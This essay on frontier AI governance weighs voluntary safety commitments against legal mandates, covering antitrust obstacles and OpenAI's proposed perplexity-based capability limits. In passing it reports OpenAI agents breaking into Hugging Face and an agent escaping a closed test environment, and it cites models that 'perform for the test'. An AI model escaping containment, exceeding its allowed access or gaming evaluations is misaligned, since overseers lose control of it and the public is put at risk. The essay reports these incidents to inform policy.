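The laws have done the most on the items where companies scored worst. Eleven of 16 companies scored zero for what they had published about the security of their model weights, and California now requires large developers to describe how they secure them. Only two met Wang and colleagues' criteria for sharing non-public information with the government, and California and the EU now require incident reporting.

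Enforcement has only recently begun. Private plaintiffs have moved quickly, and Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in cites SB 53 and an older California computer fraud law. By early December, the Commission had been able to issue fines for only four months, which is too short to judge its enforcement.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. At the end of September, Congress was at an impasse and President Trump still opposed legislation, so the Joint Commitment serves as a stopgap. Its text says that turning the measures into law over time may make sense. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for binding rules. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, an approach Khan (2026) calls "reverse federalism" in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal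 framework* lists the White House voluntary commitments among the existing building blocks.

In mid-September Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclosed that they were planning a body to supervise AI risks, modelled on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator. Noovo Info reports that Mistral and Cohere accused the American companies of wanting to set their own rules and protect their lead. Mistral and Cohere have a competitive interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. C2PA's steering committee has the same conflict of interest, and a body for frontier AI would judge far more dangerous failures, while fewer outsiders could check its work.

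## Deciding which lessons carry over to frontier AI safety

The experience with provenance is a good guide to safety promises that are hard to keep and hard for outsiders to check, such as a promise to stop training a dangerous model, but a poor guide to public promises that are easy to keep. The American developers with the strongest models all published a safety framework before any law required it, much as the largest generators marked images before August 2026.

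Antitrust law poses a problem for agreements to slow down AI development that it hardly posed for C2PA, because competitors who make such agreements may be agreeing to sell less. Agreeing on a file format doesn't involve that.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument for carrying the lesson over has three premises:

1. Provenance promises stalled where the company that had to pay did not gain.
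2. Safety commitments have the same structure, because the developer pays and the public gets most of the benefit.
3. Promises with that structure stall unless a law enforces them.

If all three are true, frontier AI safety commitments will stall without a mandate.

The premise about provenance is mostly right, but "stalled" is too strong. No EU or American law directly required platforms to read other companies' marks in September 2026, yet four platforms labelled 61% of test uploads. Having little to gain made platforms' labelling slow and patchy but didn't prevent it.

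The premise that safety has the same structure holds much better for disasters than for scandals. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is considering a $5 billion safeguard. If the safeguard makes a $10 trillion disaster 0.1 percentage points less likely, it is worth $10 billion to society. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so this benefit is worth at most $0.5 billion to the company, which wouldn't buy the safeguard on financial grounds. If the safeguard also makes a $20 billion scandal 30 percentage points less likely, the company gains another $6 billion and should buy it. These figures are invented, but they suggest that developers will spend enough to prevent embarrassing incidents and too little to prevent rare, enormous ones. The chemical companies in Responsible Care behaved similarly when they reduced accidents at their own plants but not the emissions that harmed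 other people.

The premise that only a law can help is the weakest of the three, since websites adopted HTTPS under pressure from browser makers. Cloud companies could likewise refuse to rent computing power to AI developers that have no outside evaluator, or large customers could refuse to buy from those developers. Nobody seems to be doing this on a scale that matters. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the obvious candidates among cloud companies, also develop AI models, so they have much the same conflict of interest as the platforms on C2PA's steering committee.

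The argument therefore gives good reason to expect the most burdensome promises to weaken, as Anthropic's promise to pause did, but it does not show that every safety commitment needs a law.

### Comparing the two fields

| Feature | Provenance | Frontier AI safety | Effect on voluntary safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Hundreds of toolmakers, platforms and newsrooms | A handful of leading developers | Easier |
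| Cost of keeping the promise | Low for generators, higher for platforms | Low for a report, very high for a pause | Harder |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Yes, by testing a file | Rarely, without access to the company | Harder |
| Does one defector undo the rest? | Only for deliberate deception | Possibly, if it causes a disaster or restarts the race | Harder |
| Can anyone reverse the harm? | Often, by adding a label later | Not after a catastrophe | Harder on balance |
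| Is the technical standard stable? | Fairly | No | Harder |

The small number of frontier AI developers is an advantage. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI said within a day that it would do the same, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Platforms, by contrast, took years to match each other on content labels. The advantage shrinks once other countries have to take part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some steps may be much harder than others.

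Some safety commitments would set a developer back much more than others. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If that applied to all its training, the same chips would do about a sixth less work (1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83). Pausing alone would be a much bigger setback. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months. If a developer stopped for six months while its rivals kept up that pace, its models could then handle tasks only about a third as long as its rivals' models could (2^(−6/4) ≈ 0.35).

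A developer can also break a promise that is expensive to keep without outsiders noticing, because only people inside the company can tell whether it has trained a model past its own limit. Evaluators embedded in the company make such a breach easier to detect, but only for as long as the company lets them stay.

How much damage one defector does depends on how it responds to the others' restraint. Suppose that each of six developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which makes the total risk about 5.9%. If five of them cut their risk to 0.1% and the sixth changes nothing, the total falls to about 1.5%, so their precautions are still well worth taking. But if the sixth responds by rushing to take the lead, and its own risk rises to 5%, the total is about 5.5%, and the other five have achieved almost nothing. Content provenance doesn't have this problem, because an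 image generator that doesn't watermark its output doesn't become more dangerous when its competitors watermark theirs.

The possibility of irreversible harm may make AI developers more sincere about safety commitments than platforms were about labels, but it also makes it more dangerous to wait and see whether they follow through. An assessor can wait two years to learn whether a platform is slow or unwilling, because the platform can still add labels afterwards. If a developer delays securing its model weights and thieves copy them, adding security later won't recover them.

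Finally, software can check a provenance manifest in seconds, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that AI oversight relies on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test". A company could therefore pass its own tests honestly and still misjudge how dangerous its model is.

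### The best case for voluntary cooperation

Developers may have a stronger motive to cooperate than platforms did, because a catastrophe would also hurt them and the people they care about. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the self-accelerating AI progress he expects to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

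This fear has already changed what at least one company does. A 2023 open letter asking all developers to pause for six months gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but Felstead notes that no developer paused. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI voluntarily stopped some of its most advanced training, and in September it paused again after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might cross the critical threshold for cyberattacks in its safety framework. These pauses count against the view that developers will never stop unless a law makes them.

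This evidence is still limited. OpenAI paused after incidents in its own systems, when it faced the kind of scandal that a company has financial reasons to prevent. Anthropic saw no need to pause in August. Keeping a promise to pause over a risk that hasn't yet embarrassed anyone would be a harder test.

A small group can also keep an agreement going by threatening to abandon it if anyone cheats. Suppose two developers each gain 3 a year while both hold back and 1 a year while both race. If one cheats, it gains 5 a year until the other notices, and then both race. Let d be how much each values next year compared with this year. If the other developer notices after one year, keeping the agreement pays when

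3 / (1 − d) ≥ 5 + d / (1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≥ 0.5. If it takes two years to notice, d must be at least √0.5, or about 0.71. Cooperation therefore depends heavily on how quickly developers can detect cheating, which is a good argument for embedded evaluators. It also becomes fragile if a developer believes that a year's lead would decide the race, because the threat of future competition then means little.

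Insurers, investors and customers could also press developers to keep their safety promises. An insurer might charge a developer more if it skipped the controls it had promised. This would probably work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as break-ins, because insurers have no claims history for a catastrophe and couldn't pay for one. Investors have so far shown limited interest in the most demanding promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it still sold shares to the public that November. Some customers have sued because they think slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

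The strongest argument against early legislation is that it may lock in the wrong measure. The main duties in California's SB 53 and the EU's presumption of systemic risk both depend on how many calculations a developer used to train a model. A METR researcher, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that computing power alone is a poor basis for limits, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using it more efficiently. A fixed threshold would miss a dangerous model that needed less computing power than lawmakers expected.

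This is a good reason to write laws that regulators can revise, but a weak reason to have no laws. A law can require outside access and incident reports before anyone has settled on the right capability test. Anthropic itself asked for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), so some of the people who best understand how voluntary promises work at these companies evidently don't think promises are enough.

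### The antitrust obstacle

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to coordinate a slowdown. Amodei published his essay that day, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, about the pressure not to slow down alone.

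They object to competitors deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

The public statements look like weak evidence of a binding deal. Constantin quotes Musk's reply as "Dario is right", and Altman's only specific promise was about evaluators. Neither said how much his company would slow down. But the legal problem raised by the suit would become much more serious if the companies did reach a detailed agreement.

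US antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they ordinarily condemn deals between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead explains how the legal risk grows with the strength of a pause:

| Type of pause | Legal risk | Likely value for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Low, since rivals can continue |
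| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Higher, though easier to defend | Moderate to high |
| Developers formally agree to pause together | Highest | Potentially high |

The last column is a judgement that assumes the auditor is competent and the developers comply. Felstead points out that features such as firm commitments, notices to the other developers, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause work, but they also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

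Safety may not be a defence either. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI differently because the possible harms are catastrophic and fall on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of up to three times the harm.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Senators also sought an exemption, but others doubted that the companies needed or deserved one:

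- Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).
- The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the exemption they sought as broad.
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).
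- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks.
- Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have several lawful ways to work together on safety.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether safety cooperation between competitors fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Felstead had earlier proposed in Lawfare either updated guidance or protection in law, perhaps modelled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. The EU abolished individual antitrust exemptions in 2004, so companies there can't request one.

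Guidance is probably enough for sharing test results, reporting incidents or hiring the same evaluator. It would be a weak basis for a joint limit on capabilities, which looks much more like an agreement to limit output. A general exemption would solve the legal problem but let the companies choose limits that suited them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down.

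A law that set the limits itself would be better than either. Felstead notes that the antitrust problem would largely disappear, since obeying a legal duty isn't a conspiracy. Antitrust therefore strengthens the case for mandating the one kind of promise that companies can't easily make together without legal protection. Felstead considers such a law unlikely in the near term.

### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

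On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The post followed an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Co-founder Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. The proposal is a useful test case because nobody has yet settled the details that will determine whether it works.

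OpenAI has promised very little so far about capability limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises two principles: limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. But the post doesn't state the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. An assessor can't score a promise without those details, so for now it belongs with the things companies merely recognise as important.

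Each company would measure itself. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. For each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then average these values. This average is called the loss, and lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

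The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.1 means the newer model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between about two equally likely fragments of text.

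OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code, so their scores aren't comparable. Even on a shared test, average losses per fragment wouldn't be comparable if the models cut text into fragments differently. Suppose one model cuts a passage into 250 fragments with an average loss of 0.90, and another cuts it into 300 with an average loss of 0.75. Both have a total loss of 225, so they predict the passage equally well, but a rule that forbade an average loss below 0.80 would stop only the second. An independent evaluator could avoid both problems by testing models on the same secret passage and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters.

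**Who bears the burden?** The burden is greatest for the company nearest the limit, because it has to wait while others catch up. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, adds that even publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position. Users also wait longer for better models, which is the harm the September lawsuit alleges.

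A fixed ceiling lets slower developers catch up with the leader, while a limit on how fast everyone may improve would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. The accusation of "moat-digging" therefore fits the second kind of limit better.

With only a loss limit, defection would mostly go undetected. A company could train a model past the limit and use it only for its own research, leaving outsiders nothing to test. A sudden improvement in its products might raise suspicion, but later training could also explain that. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI names no outside verifier in either of its essays, while Kaplan's reply includes embedded evaluators and independent testers. Kaplan's answer is better because an evaluator could confirm each quarter that a company had stayed within the limit without publishing the exact score, which would also reduce the commercial cost of taking part.

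### Whether perplexity is a sound yardstick

Perplexity, a measure calculated from a model's loss, is useful for tracking progress but unsafe as the only limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own scores, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It is easy to game, and it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. If a rule capped only pretraining, the first stage, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

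Loss can miss large differences in capability, as OpenAI's older models show. The Rupture Brief, citing Kaplan's post, reports that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broader capability index. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A ceiling just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the progress that OpenAI made before the end of 2025.

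In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure this gap using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that rate applied to the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under a perplexity cap (1 / 0.52), with a range of 1.3 to 2.9 years. Ivanov isn't sure the result would transfer. It might well overstate how much a cap would slow progress, since companies would have a new reason to concentrate on whatever the cap didn't cover.

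Doubling the time available would still be valuable. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around. A sensible rule would use it as one of several triggers for review. A developer would have to stop if either the model's perplexity or the finished model's test results crossed a limit, so it couldn't avoid review by shifting effort from one stage of training to the other.

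### What should trigger a law

The companies deserve a short period to complete the proposal. Altman linked it to the Joint Commitment, whose deadlines run to the end of January 2027. A fair test would be whether, by mid-2027, the leading developers have published a first limit and let an outside evaluator measure them against it. If one of them refuses, or crosses the limit without consequences, voluntary agreement will have failed in the most important respect.

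Legislators shouldn't wait for that failure before drafting a law, though. New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. The Rupture Brief reports that Pachocki, in an essay, places the next major range of capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 and considers the necessary advances conceivable as early as 2027. If a legislature started work only after a company had crossed a dangerous limit, the law could take effect a year too late.

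A better plan is to first pass a law that requires the largest developers to admit independent evaluators and report both loss and capability test results, and that lets a regulator change the tests. The same law could let the regulator impose a temporary limit if evaluators found that a company's safeguards had fallen behind its models. Developers that stopped under such an order would face far less antitrust risk than if they had agreed among themselves to stop.
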